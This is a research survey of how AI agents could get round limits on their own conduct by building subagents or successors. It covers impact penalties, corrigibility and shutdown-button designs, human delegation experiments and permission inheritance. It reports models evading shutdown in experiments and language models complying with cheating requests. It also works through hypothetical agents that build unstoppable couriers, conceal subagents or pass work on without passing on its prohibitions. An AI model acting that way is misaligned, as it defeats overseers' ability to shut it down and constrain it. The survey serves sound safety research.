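Designers can avoid the subagent loophole with a non-indexical measure, which depends only on the state of the world. The leading example is "twenty billion questions", from a paper by Armstrong and Levinstein. Designers choose a huge number of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The agent predicts what each would be if nobody had ever switched it on, and receives a penalty for any difference. If its subagent changes the air pressure in Dhaka, the agent receives the same penalty as if it had done so itself.

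Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, is indexical because it measures how easily the agent itself could reach each possible state of the world. It averages the losses compared with the baseline. They wanted it to distinguish breaking one vase from breaking a hundred. A simpler test of whether the agent can undo what it has done gives both the same maximum penalty. Relative reachability ignores gains, whereas attainable utility preservation counts them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the futures attainable utility preservation protects are "the agent's own options".

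Armstrong's summary for the three measures, when the comparison is with never having acted, is as follows:

| Measure | Can the agent build a subagent? | Does this neutralise the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Mostly |

Relative reachability does well here because it only prevents the agent from losing options, and a subagent doesn't help the agent get around that. If designers changed it to penalise gains as well, it would have the same weakness as attainable utility. Naiff and Goel also doubt that it would restrain a very powerful agent, because such an agent might cause enormous changes and still be able to reach other states of the world.

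Twenty billion questions has the best result but has other drawbacks. Somebody has to choose the facts, and a bad choice could be disastrous. Naiff and Goel repeat an example of Armstrong's in which an AI discovers that it has very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. The list therefore has to reflect what people care about, but impact penalties were attractive partly because they seemed to require so little knowledge of human values.

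The measure also depends on the agent's predictions. An agent that can alter its model of the world has a reason to make itself believe that the air pressure in Dhaka hasn't changed. Because the measure compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted, the agent also has a reason to cancel out the good it does, as with the vase.

"Twenty billion questions" is milder than a limit on everybody's holdings, because it compares the world with the one that would have existed anyway. Other people would have had their property in that world too, so the agent has no reason to take it. But if people use the agent's work to become richer or healthier than they would have been, their gains count against the agent.

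### Impact penalties since 2023

Naiff and Goel concluded that low impact was promising but that researchers still had serious difficulties even defining it. They also worried about setting the weight on the impact penalty. A cautious designer would start with a very high weight and lower it until the agent did something useful. But there may be no range of weights in which the agent is both useful and safe, or the agent may foresee long-term effects that the designer can't.

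These ideas are still used, mostly as parts of other methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline to penalise an agent's harmful side effects. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of Turner's penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites the side-effects literature, whose baselines resemble its own standard for judging how badly an agent has performed.

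According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), developers of language models often use a different kind of restraint: they keep a model close to the version that existed before its final training, or stop that training early. Both methods limit what the model learns to do and how useful it can become, and neither requires measuring its power over the world.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that an AI system should manage human power instead of limiting its own. A subagent wouldn't get around this goal by being in a different place from its maker, because the goal measures what humans can do. But the paper acknowledges that such a system might sometimes refuse to let people pause it, and that the power gap between individual humans and AI systems might grow.

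*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses attainable utility preservation in a design for an agent with five goals, in order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. The impact term is a version of Turner's penalty that uses the agent's beliefs about a world it can only partly observe. The goals are weighted so unequally that success at the task can't make up for a failure on any of the others.

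The impact term is therefore more like a friar's vow than an ordinary penalty, and it gives the agent the same strong reason to look for a subagent that the limit doesn't cover. Nayebi's design requires every agent that the first one starts to have the same five goals, word for word, rather than trying to detect such subagents from their effects.

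## Successors that do not inherit their maker's limits

Some limits concern an agent's own conduct, such as how hard it pursues a goal or whether it lets people switch it off. An agent can fully obey such a limit and still build a successor without it. This problem arises however designers measure power. Nayebi's design addresses it by requiring every new agent to have the same five goals.

### Settling for enough

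*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives an early version of the argument. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set level. Satisficers look safer because a machine that needs only nine paperclips has no obvious use for large amounts of steel. The satisficer in Armstrong's example counts each paperclip as one unit of utility and accepts an expected total of nine, so a 90% chance of ten paperclips is enough.

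Suppose this agent has a complicated plan for making paperclips. It could carry out the plan itself, or it could turn itself into a maximiser with the same goal and let the maximiser carry it out. A maximiser always makes the best available choice and a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one, so

E(paperclips with a maximiser at work) ≥ E(paperclips with a satisficer at work).

The satisficer's goal doesn't penalize having more than nine, so the satisficer loses nothing by rewriting itself. If the rewrite is easy and the plan is hard, the rewrite is the easier way to get enough.

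That shows only that a satisficer might become a maximiser, since any other plan that reached nine would satisfy it equally well. A commenter gave an example in which it must become one. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can accept nine or refuse them and get ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, so her expected total is 8.5, below her target. If she became a maximiser, she would refuse the nine, and her expected total would be exactly 9. An agent that could commit itself to a strategy in advance wouldn't need to rewrite itself, but it would still behave like a maximiser. Armstrong adds that a satisficer unsure of working out the right strategy might become a maximiser as a precaution.

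The argument assumes that the satisficer cares about the *expected* number of paperclips. Several commenters preferred to define it as an agent that values the first nine paperclips and none after that. A one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips satisfies Armstrong's agent, because the expected number is ten. The commenters' agent would value the same gamble at nine millionths of a paperclip, and wouldn't want a successor that took such gambles. Armstrong replied that their agent was already a maximiser of a quantity with an upper limit, and that the dispute was now about words. The definition still matters to a designer, because the commenters' agent has no reason to build something that wants unlimited paperclips, although it might still go to extremes to make sure it gets nine.

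Armstrong also assumes that the maximiser would share its maker's goal, that making one is easy, and that nobody penalises agents for being maximisers. If a satisficer could reach its target by staying as it is, the argument would give it no reason to change.

One commenter worried more about satisficers that build a separate "maximising resource-gathering minion", which may keep gathering unsupervised after its maker has enough. The maker doesn't have to change to build one, and it still stops at nine, as its designers intended.

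### The conditions for a corrigible agent

Researchers have studied the problem in more detail for a different limit, that an agent should shut down when people tell it to. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people who try to correct it. At a minimum, it must tolerate their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it or shut it down as it creates new systems or modifies itself, so any agents it creates must be corrigible too.

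To make this manageable, they study an agent with a shutdown button. Its designers have written a normal goal, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown goal that rewards stopping safely. They want to combine these into one goal that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
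4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues the normal goal.

The fourth condition matters because shutting down one program may not stop what it started. Carey (2024) points out in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that a system that has copied itself may keep influencing the world after it is shut down. The safety guarantee he proves therefore requires the system to be cautious as well as obedient, and the overseer to be vigilant.

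How strongly AI systems resist shutdown is uncertain. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When told to allow it, o3 got around it only 2% of the time and GPT-5 never did, but Grok 4 still did 72% of the time. Thorstad thinks the results for most of the other models count against widespread resistance. The experiment concerned only a model's own shutdown, so it bears on the second condition but not on the fourth.

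### Why indifference leaves successors out

The obvious way to combine the two goals is to have the agent pursue the normal goal until someone presses the button, and the shutdown goal after that. This agent wants a shutdown to go well if one happens, so according to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, it would write a shutdown function into its own code if it didn't already have one. But the agent will usually expect to do better in one of the two cases. If shutdown scores too low, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button, and if it scores too high, a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

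Utility indifference, an idea of Armstrong's, removes both incentives by adjusting the score. Let *N*(*a*) be the average score that action *a* earns on the normal goal if nobody presses the button, and *S*(*a*) its average score on the shutdown goal if somebody does. When someone presses the button, the designers add

*f*(*a*) = *N*(*a*) − *S*(*a*)

to the agent's score. The average score for *a* is then *N*(*a*) whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent won't give up anything on its normal goal to change the chance of a shutdown.

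Soares and colleagues show what this does to the fourth condition with the example of an agent that runs a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. Suppose it takes slightly longer to write software that halts the machines when someone presses the button. The scores might be as follows:

| | Software that obeys the button | Software that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
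| Shutdown goal, if somebody presses | 10 | −1,000 |
| Adjustment | +89 | +1,100 |
| Adjusted score, if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

Without the adjustment, and with an even chance that somebody presses the button, the obedient software scores 54.5 on average and software that ignores the button scores −450. The agent would write the obedient software, but it would also have a reason to keep people from pressing the button, because that software scores 99 if nobody presses it and 10 if somebody does. With the adjustment, the agent writes software that ignores the button, because doing so gains it one point. Runaway machinery still scores very badly under the shutdown goal, but the adjustment fully compensates the agent for that.

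Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the gain on the normal goal and however large the loss on the shutdown goal. The agent would have no reason to prefer software that ignores the shutdown button if software that obeys it were equally convenient. Before anyone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like one that is certain nobody ever will, so it places no value on the software's ability to shut down.

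This kind of indifference can give the agent a reason to build a device that presses the agent's button. Suppose the agent will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its average is 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The adjustment is based on the agent's score when the button is unpressed, which is now always 10, so its average rises to 10.

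Soares and colleagues think this second fault might be fixable with a different way of reasoning about what would happen if nobody pressed the button. They are less hopeful about the method itself, because the compensation that causes the problem is central to it. Armstrong's version avoids the problem, but it produces an agent that acts on false beliefs and accepts bad gambles.

### Lives of equal length

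In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He notes that his definition leaves out another requirement of corrigibility, that an agent keep cooperating as it creates subagents. Thorstad likewise sets aside the preservation of shutdown behaviour. An agent could therefore meet either writer's definition and still build machinery that nobody can stop.

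Thornley proves that agents satisfying some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to control their own shutdown button. One condition is that the agent's preferences are complete, which roughly means that, given any two options, it either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. People's preferences often aren't like this. Someone may be unable to choose between a week in Rome and a week in the Alps, and still be unable to choose when the hotel in Rome adds free breakfast. If they had regarded the two holidays as exactly equal, the breakfast would have made them prefer Rome. Thornley calls this lack of preference a preferential gap.

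In a post also called *The Shutdown Problem*, he proposes training agents to have such a gap between any two possible lives of different lengths. A life's length is the time until the agent shuts down. The agent can have ordinary preferences between lives of the same length, which make it useful, but no improvement to a longer life makes the agent prefer it to a shorter one. It chooses between the two at random.

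Most of a real agent's actions don't fix when it will be shut down, but only make an early shutdown more or less likely. Thornley therefore adds a condition that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to shift probability from one to the other. Someone who likes two flavours of ice cream and will take either wouldn't pay the shop to make one of them more likely. Thornley calls the resulting agent neutral. It chooses one option over another if the first is at least as good for every possible shutdown time and better for some, regardless of how the two options affect the chance of each time. An earlier version of the proposal used a similar principle, Timestep Dominance.

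For example, suppose a courier robot's owner may switch it off at noon or in the evening. It could spend part of the morning disabling its switch:

| | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch first |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels if it stops at noon | 4 | 3 |
| Parcels if it stops in the evening | 10 | 9 |
| Chance that it stops at noon | 90% | 10% |
| Average number of parcels | 4.6 | 8.4 |

A robot that maximised the average would disable the switch. A neutral robot compares the first two rows and leaves the switch alone because that is better in both. This works only if resisting shutdown uses resources the robot could put toward its goal. Thornley expects that it almost always will, since resistance takes time and energy.

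### Whether neutrality covers what the robot builds

The length of the robot's life depends only on when the robot itself shuts down, so Thornley's condition is indexical. Suppose the robot could build a second courier, and that it cares about every parcel delivered during the five-day week, including those delivered after its own shutdown. An obedient courier stops when its maker does. One that ignores the button takes slightly longer to program, which costs one parcel, but it works all week:

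| Parcels by the end of the week | No second courier | Obedient courier | Courier that ignores the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker stops at noon on the first day | 4 | 7 | 48 |
| Maker stops that evening | 10 | 19 | 54 |

The third option is better in both rows, so a robot that follows neutrality will build the courier that nobody can stop. The robot still allows its own shutdown, as its designers wanted, but the courier keeps making deliveries afterward.

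The condition does cover some subagents. If the second robot's only purpose were to stand in front of the first one's switch, building it would mean fewer parcels and otherwise affect only the chance of an early shutdown, so a neutral robot wouldn't build it. But neutrality doesn't limit a subagent that is useful in its own right and also happens to be hard to stop.

Thornley accepts that it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer to build subagents that people can shut down, but he thinks the problem is less serious because software agents are easy to copy exactly, and a copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. To make a capable subagent that isn't neutral, an agent would probably have to train one, and would then have trouble getting the subagent to do what it wants. He also thinks designers could watch for agents making such subagents more easily than for every possible way of resisting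 shutdown.

The point about copying applies well to agents that need more workers like themselves, but less well to the software for heavy machinery, which isn't a copy of the agent that wrote it. An agent with internet access might also delegate work to another company's model, which nobody had trained to be neutral.

The loophole remains even when the successor is an exact copy. Two couriers with separate shutdown switches, each neutral only about its own shutdown, have a reason to keep each other running, because fewer parcels arrive if one stops. A shared switch would help only if neither courier could tamper with the other's receiver.

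Thornley's other reassurance is that neutral agents won't sacrifice anything to hide what they are doing merely to avoid being shut down. If one builds a dangerous subagent, it will probably do so openly, and people can step in. Hiding the subagent would benefit its maker only if people who noticed it would stop it and leave the maker running. Thornley expects them to shut down the maker too. But a company that depended on the first courier might well scrap the second and keep using the first, which would then have a reason to conceal the second.

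Other critics doubt that the gaps would last. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to bind or modify themselves in ways that make those preferences complete. (The subagents in the title are parts of a single agent, not agents that it builds.) The modified agent would be a successor with preferences about its own shutdown, which Thornley wanted to avoid.

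One reason an agent might close the gaps in its preferences is that they seem to leave it open to bad trades. Someone who can't choose between a holiday in Rome and one in the Alps might swap Rome with breakfast for the Alps, and then the Alps for Rome without breakfast. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a reply to Wentworth and Lorell, argues that agents with gaps need not end up with worse options in this way. Thornley answers that an agent can make a plan and stick to it, for instance by refusing the second swap because it once had the breakfast. This seems to show that the agent isn't forced to close its gaps, though it doesn't guarantee that a trained agent will keep them.

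### Writing creations into the goal

One remedy is to extend the limit to whatever the agent makes. In the construction example, the designers had already done this in the shutdown goal, but the adjustment cancelled it. They could instead put the limit in the normal goal by deducting 5 points for machinery that ignores the button. Obedient software would then score 99 and disobedient software 95, so the agent would write the obedient software. But if obedience lowered the score by 8 points instead of one, the obedient software would score 92, and the agent would write the disobedient software despite the deduction.

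Designers therefore have to decide how much effort an agent should put into keeping its successors obedient. Soares and colleagues see a tension between the fourth and fifth conditions, since effort spent on obedience is not available for the agent's normal goal. An agent told to ensure obedience "at all costs" might spend enormous resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down, as Bostrom's agent does with its 32 paperclips.

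The limit also has to apply to later generations. If the goal is only "build nothing that ignores the button", the agent can build an obedient successor that is free to build a disobedient one. Each successor must have the same clause, including the requirement to pass it on. Even if each generation has a 99% chance of keeping the clause, the chance that all of the first fifty do is about 60%.

The agent would also have to recognise its own creations, which raises the problem of the boulder, and check that they obey. No method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will always respond to a shutdown command. The agent could restrict itself to programs simple enough to check, or to exact copies of itself, but it would then give up many useful designs. Nayebi's word-for-word rule involves a similar restriction on goals.

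Soares and colleagues have a more basic objection to penalties of this sort. They consider penalizing an agent for deception, for blocking its shutdown button, and for building agents without shutdown buttons. They find the approach generally unsatisfactory because an agent that still has an incentive to bring about the forbidden result will search for ways to do so that the penalties don't cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

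### Removing the motive to create

They would rather build an agent without that motive. Designers could make the courier's goal count only parcels delivered before its own shutdown. It would then gain nothing from having a second courier keep working for the rest of the week. The first courier would prefer an obedient successor, because programming a disobedient one would mean delivering one parcel fewer. But if obedience took the extra programming, it would prefer the disobedient one, so this change removes only the motive to build something that outlasts its maker.

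It would also give the robot no reason to park safely or leave its parcels where someone can find them, because the robot would ignore everything after its shutdown. Soares and colleagues raise a related difficulty about the construction project, where an agent that stopped controlling its machinery as soon as someone pressed the button could endanger people nearby.

A stronger version would count only the parcels that the robot carries itself. The aim would then be indexical, like the limit, and the robot would gain nothing by building a second courier to deliver for it. Designers would still have to specify whether a modified version of the robot is the same robot. For Armstrong's satisficer, Sally, they would have to treat a modified version as a different agent, or she could still turn herself into a maximiser and claim the ten paperclips as her own.

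Thorstad complains that technical solutions to the shutdown problem already impose a high "safety tax", meaning they make models perform worse. This remedy would probably add to it, because the robot would turn down help even when its owner needed the parcels delivered sooner. A company that wanted an agent to write its software could hardly use the remedy, since it wants the very things the agent creates.

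## Experiments on delegation, and rules for AI agents that delegate

Armstrong's robot builds a subagent because a formula makes that worthwhile. Economists have tested whether people similarly delegate choices that they might hesitate to make themselves. Many of these experiments adapt the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the others must accept the result.

### Hiring someone to share less

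*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which principals either decided repeatedly how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decisions, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals tended to choose the agents who gave away the least.

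A principal in this position can replace an agent who turns out to be generous, without having to ask anyone to be selfish. Doing so raises *r*, the probability that a dependent achieves the aim. The agent may feel that he is only carrying out orders. A recipient can then end up with almost nothing, although neither the principal nor the agent feels responsible.

### Who gets the blame

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied how people judge someone who delegates. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with 20 points to divide. A dictator could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 points each to the dictator and a second player and 1 point each to two receivers. In some versions, the dictator could also leave the choice to the second player, who earned the same as the dictator under either split. In some versions, one receiver,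 picked at random, could give up a point to deduct up to seven points in total from the others.

When the dictator chose the unfair split himself, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from him. When he delegated and the second player chose it, they took only 1.31 points from him and 3.96 from the second player. Delegation was risky for the dictator, because only 40% of the second players chose the unfair split. It still paid best on average:

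0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93 points,

compared with 4.73 for choosing the unfair split directly and 4.80 for choosing the fair one.

| What the dictator could do | Could receivers punish? | Dictators who delegated | Groups that got the unfair split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose either split | No | – | 65% |
| Choose either split | Yes | – | 38% |
| Choose either split or delegate | No | 17% | 80% |
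| Choose either split or delegate | Yes | 56% | 39% |
| Choose the fair split or delegate | Yes | 78% | 50% |

The threat of punishment more than tripled the rate of delegation. Without it, two thirds of the dictators who could have delegated chose the unfair split themselves. Most of the delegation in this experiment therefore seems to come from fear of punishment, and little from conscience.

Delegation also changed who made the unfair choices more than it changed how many there were. With punishment, 38% of groups got the unfair split when dictators had to decide for themselves, and 39% when they could delegate. Once dictators could delegate, the share who chose the fair split themselves fell from 63% to 28%, and the share who chose the unfair split themselves fell from 38% to 17%. So those who delegated probably included many who would otherwise have chosen the fair split.

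The version in the last row of the table is the closest to a limit on one's own conduct. These dictators could not choose the unfair split, but they could appoint someone who could, and more than three quarters did so. Half of the groups ended up with the unfair split, which is no improvement on the 39% among groups whose dictators were free to choose it. Each version had only 36 groups, so the difference may be due to chance. The experimenters imposed the limit by removing an option, so the dictators had not adopted it as a goal.

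### Measuring a delegator's share

Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a measure of responsibility. They ask how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair result. Suppose a share α of dictators choose the unfair split themselves, a share δ delegate, and a share β of the second players choose the unfair split when they get the chance. Before anyone moves, the probability of the unfair split is α + δβ. If the dictator delegates, the probability becomes β, and if the second player then chooses the unfair split, it becomes 1. The dictator's share of the total rise is

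(β − α − δβ) ÷ (1 − α − δβ),

or zero if delegating made the unfair split less likely.

In the version with delegation and punishment, α was 0.17, δ was 0.56 and β was 0.40. The probability of the unfair split was therefore about 0.39 at the start, and delegating raised it only to 0.40. On those figures, the dictator bears about 2% of the responsibility. The receivers punished him more heavily than that, and about a quarter of the points they took from the two players came from him. But the measure depends on the rates the receivers believed in, and they didn't know the true ones. Across the versions of the game, the measure explained punishment better than measures based on unequal results or bad intentions.

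In another version, the dictator could delegate only to a die, which had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. Unlike another player, a die can't be responsible for anything, so the measure assigns all the responsibility to the dictator. Receivers took 2.98 points from him when the die came out unfair, much more than when another player had decided but less than the 4.64 they took when he chose the unfair split himself.

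On this measure, a dictator who could choose a delegate certain to be unfair would also bear all the responsibility, because the delegate's move wouldn't raise the probability of an unfair outcome any further. This applies to a robot that writes its subagent's program and knows what the subagent will do, but less clearly to a friar, who couldn't be sure that the man holding a gift of money would ever spend it.

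### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Receiving Credit*, Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022) repeated the version with delegation and punishment online, with American students. Delegating still shifted blame, but less than before. Receivers took 1.96 points from a dictator who chose the unfair split and 1 point from one whose delegate chose it. Only 12% of the 52 dictators delegated, compared with 56% in Zurich.

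Argenton and his co-authors suggest that the many dictators who chose the fair split directly may be part of the reason, and call for more research on whether people delegate to avoid blame. Judging by their figures, mild punishment may be another reason. A dictator who chose the unfair split himself still kept about 7.0 points on average. Only 24% of the delegates chose it, so delegating was worth about 5.6 points. In the earlier worked example, an agent delegates only if the penalty it avoids is larger than what it loses through an unreliable dependent. That condition held on average for the dictators in Zurich, but not for the ones online.

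*Receiving Credit* is mainly about what happens when receivers can reward people instead of punishing them. A dictator who chose the fair split himself got a larger reward than one whose delegate chose it. People who delegate to avoid blame for a bad result therefore also give up some of the credit for a good one.

In *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022) repeated experiments on related excuses. They fully reproduced the finding that people act more selfishly when they can avoid learning how their choice affects someone else. They only partly reproduced two other findings, with smaller effects, including the finding that people treat a small risk that a charity won't receive its money as a reason to give less.

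The same participants took part in more than one of these tests, so Ahumada and colleagues could check whether people who used one excuse also used the others. They found no such connection. Although none of the three excuses was delegation, this is a reason not to assume that some people are loophole-seekers by character and that a vow would fail only for them.

### Cheating through a machine

Software has made delegation easy, and it lets people give instructions in ways that would be odd with a human assistant. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked participants to report ten rolls of a die. Each report paid its number in cents, so anyone could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

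In the first study, 597 people took part. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a simple program do it. They gave the program its instructions in one of three ways:

- **Rules.** The participant stated which number to report for each possible roll.
- **Examples.** The participant chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from. In one set every report was honest, in another some were too high, and in the third every report was a six.
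- **A goal.** The participant turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. This fell to about 75% with rules, 50% with examples and 15% with the dial. Köbis and his co-authors attribute the pattern to the discomfort people feel when they see themselves, or are seen, as dishonest. Turning a dial towards profit can produce the same lie as writing "if the roll is 1, report 6", but without the person having to state it.

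The figure for the dial needs some care because a person who set it just one notch from the honest end counted as a partial cheat. The main findings still held when Köbis and colleagues analyzed the reported numbers instead of these categories, and when they changed the dial's labels.

A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to use the program. About half delegated with each type of instruction, though the researchers had expected more to do so when the instructions could be vague. Levels of honesty among those who delegated were much the same as in the first study. So the vaguer instructions changed what people asked for once they were using the program, but didn't draw people to it in order to cheat.

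These results bear on the Buddhist rules on hints, which work reasonably well when the steward can ignore a hint. A program that acts on every hint removes that check, and the hint then mostly spares the person giving it from saying outright what he wants.

### How people and language models followed the instructions

The third study used written instructions, which can be given to a person or a machine in the same form. The researchers recruited 390 people to write the instructions and another 975 to carry them out, with a financial incentive to comply. They also gave the instructions to four large language models (programs that produce text in response to text): GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

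People said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked for more of it from machines than from humans. Many of the human agents who were told to cheat as much as possible reported honestly instead, even though it cost them money. Among the machine agents, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of these instructions and the other three models with 98%.

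In a fourth study, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, knowing that 35% of what they declared would go to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machines to declare 83% of the income and humans 85%. The models complied with fewer requests for full cheating than in the die game, but complying was still the most common response for all four. Across the two games, humans complied with roughly 25% to 40% of such requests and machines with 60% to 95%.

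Delegation therefore increases cheating here even if people are no more willing to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person. People ask more often because machines are easy to use, and machines refuse less often. The tested models all came out in 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

Köbis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants chose an agent by its past reports instead of giving it instructions. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. Hamman's principals did something similar. A rule that covers only instructions to a dependent has no effect on a person who gets what she wants by choosing the right dependent.

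Delegating to a machine doesn't always lead to worse behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more prosocial behaviour with delegation in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Unlike in the die game, each player has a stake in the group's success, so a delegate that contributes nothing may serve its own principal badly. In the third and fourth of Köbis's studies, 74% of participants also said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

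### Why none of this tests a vow

The experiments give fairly good evidence that people follow some norms more strictly in what they do themselves than in what they let others do for them. But a norm against cheating exists mainly to protect someone else. The Red Cross loses the same amount whether a taxpayer or her software hides the income, so delegation defeats the norm's purpose. Delegation need not defeat the purpose of a vow of poverty, which may be meant only to free a friar from managing property.

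The participants were strangers making decisions about small sums, usually once, and none had taken a vow. Friars and monks promise in public to live under a rule for years, among others who have made the same promise and can hold them to it. A person who turns a dial for 60 cents may behave differently from one who has built his life around owning nothing. An experiment closer to the friars' case would have people choose a limit they cared about, and then test whether they looked for a steward.

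### A prohibition that binds one agent

Köbis and colleagues tried to stop the language models from cheating by adding reminders of varying strictness. The mildest was that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity, and a more specific one was that misreporting a die roll is a form of dishonesty. The strictest read "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They placed each reminder either in the general instructions the model receives before a task or at the end of the participant's message.

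Almost all these reminders reduced cheating overall, but in the die game only GPT-4 became mostly honest with each one. The other three models still complied with most requests to cheat unless the strictest reminder came at the end of the participant's message. This is inconvenient for designers, who would prefer one general rule to a separate prohibition for each task.

Even the strictest reminder prohibits only the model itself from misreporting and doesn't restrict what the model may ask of others. This made no difference in the experiment, because the models had nobody to delegate to. But an AI agent that writes software, for example, may start several subagents and give each a part of the job. It could then instruct one of them to report the die rolls without passing on the prohibition.

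A designer could require agents to copy every limit into the instructions they write. This works for a ban on lying, since an honest agent with honest subagents produces honest reports, but it works much less well for a limit on holdings. Suppose an agent may hold no more than $50 and starts a hundred subagents with the same limit. The subagents can all obey it and still hold $5,000 in total, because the limit is still indexical after copying and each copy applies only to the subagent that receives it.

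### Authority that passes down

A standard way to control delegates in computer systems is to give them no more authority than their delegator has. The idea is much older than computers. A tenant can let a friend stay in his flat, but he can't give the friend the right to sell it.

In symbols, let *P* be the set of things an agent has permission to do and *D* the set it permits a subagent to do on its behalf. The rule is

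*D* ⊆ *P*,

which means that everything in *D* must also be in *P*. If the subagent starts another subagent, the same rule applies again, so permissions can shrink along the chain but never grow.

Suppose a company has an AI agent that orders office supplies. The agent may read the stock list and spend $50 a week with one supplier. It can let a subagent read the list, or spend $20 with that supplier. It can't let the subagent read the payroll, because the agent can't read it either. An attacker who took over the subagent could do no more harm to the company than the agent could.

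Money needs an extra condition because a budget, unlike permission to read a list, gets used up. If the agent could give each of ten subagents permission to spend $50, none would have more authority than the agent, but together they could spend $500. The company has to make them share one budget, so that whatever the agent passes on comes out of its own allowance.

With that condition, the rule protects what belongs to the company and stops an agent from gaining more authority by creating more subagents.

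### Means that come from somewhere else

The rule covers only what the delegator passes down. Suppose the supply agent needs $2,000 of equipment and finds another firm's AI agent, which has its own account and is willing to buy the equipment and lend it. The supply agent gives that agent only a description of what it needs, so *D* is practically empty and the rule is satisfied however much money the other agent has.

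If *M* is the set of things the delegate can do with means of its own, or with means that a third party gives it, then what it can do for the delegator is

*D* ∪ *M*,

that is, anything in either set. Inherited authority restricts *D* and leaves *M* alone. For most purposes this is sensible. A company that hires a plumber wants him to bring his own tools, and it would be absurd to forbid him to own a van because the office manager doesn't have one.

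It matters when the limit is meant to restrict the delegator's power. Donors provided both the pope's title to a friar's house and a steward's fund for robes, so these arrangements comply with the rule that nobody can pass on more than he has.

The second robot in Armstrong's grid is slightly different because its maker built it from loose parts, so it had powers that came from neither its maker's permissions nor a donor. A system of permissions would restrict it only if somebody had already made the parts, the corridor and the buttons subject to that system.

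Designers could add a rule that a subagent may use only the resources its delegator gives it. This is practical if the company runs the subagent and can see its accounts. It is much harder to apply to another firm's agent, which would have to separate the resources it uses for one client from everything else it has. Designers could also count the delegate's resources against the delegator's limit, as securities law does with shares held through a trustee. The supply agent would then have to know what the other agent owns before asking it for anything.

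An experiment on AI agents could show whether any of this matters in practice. None of the experiments above gave an AI system both a limit on its own holdings and a chance to delegate. Researchers could give an agent a task that needs $100, forbid it to hold more than $50, and make available a second agent with its own account. A comparison group would need the same task without the limit, because agents often delegate for convenience. If the agents with the limit delegated more, researchers could reword the limit from "you must not hold more than $50" to "no agent working on this task may hold more than $50" and see whether the difference disappeared.
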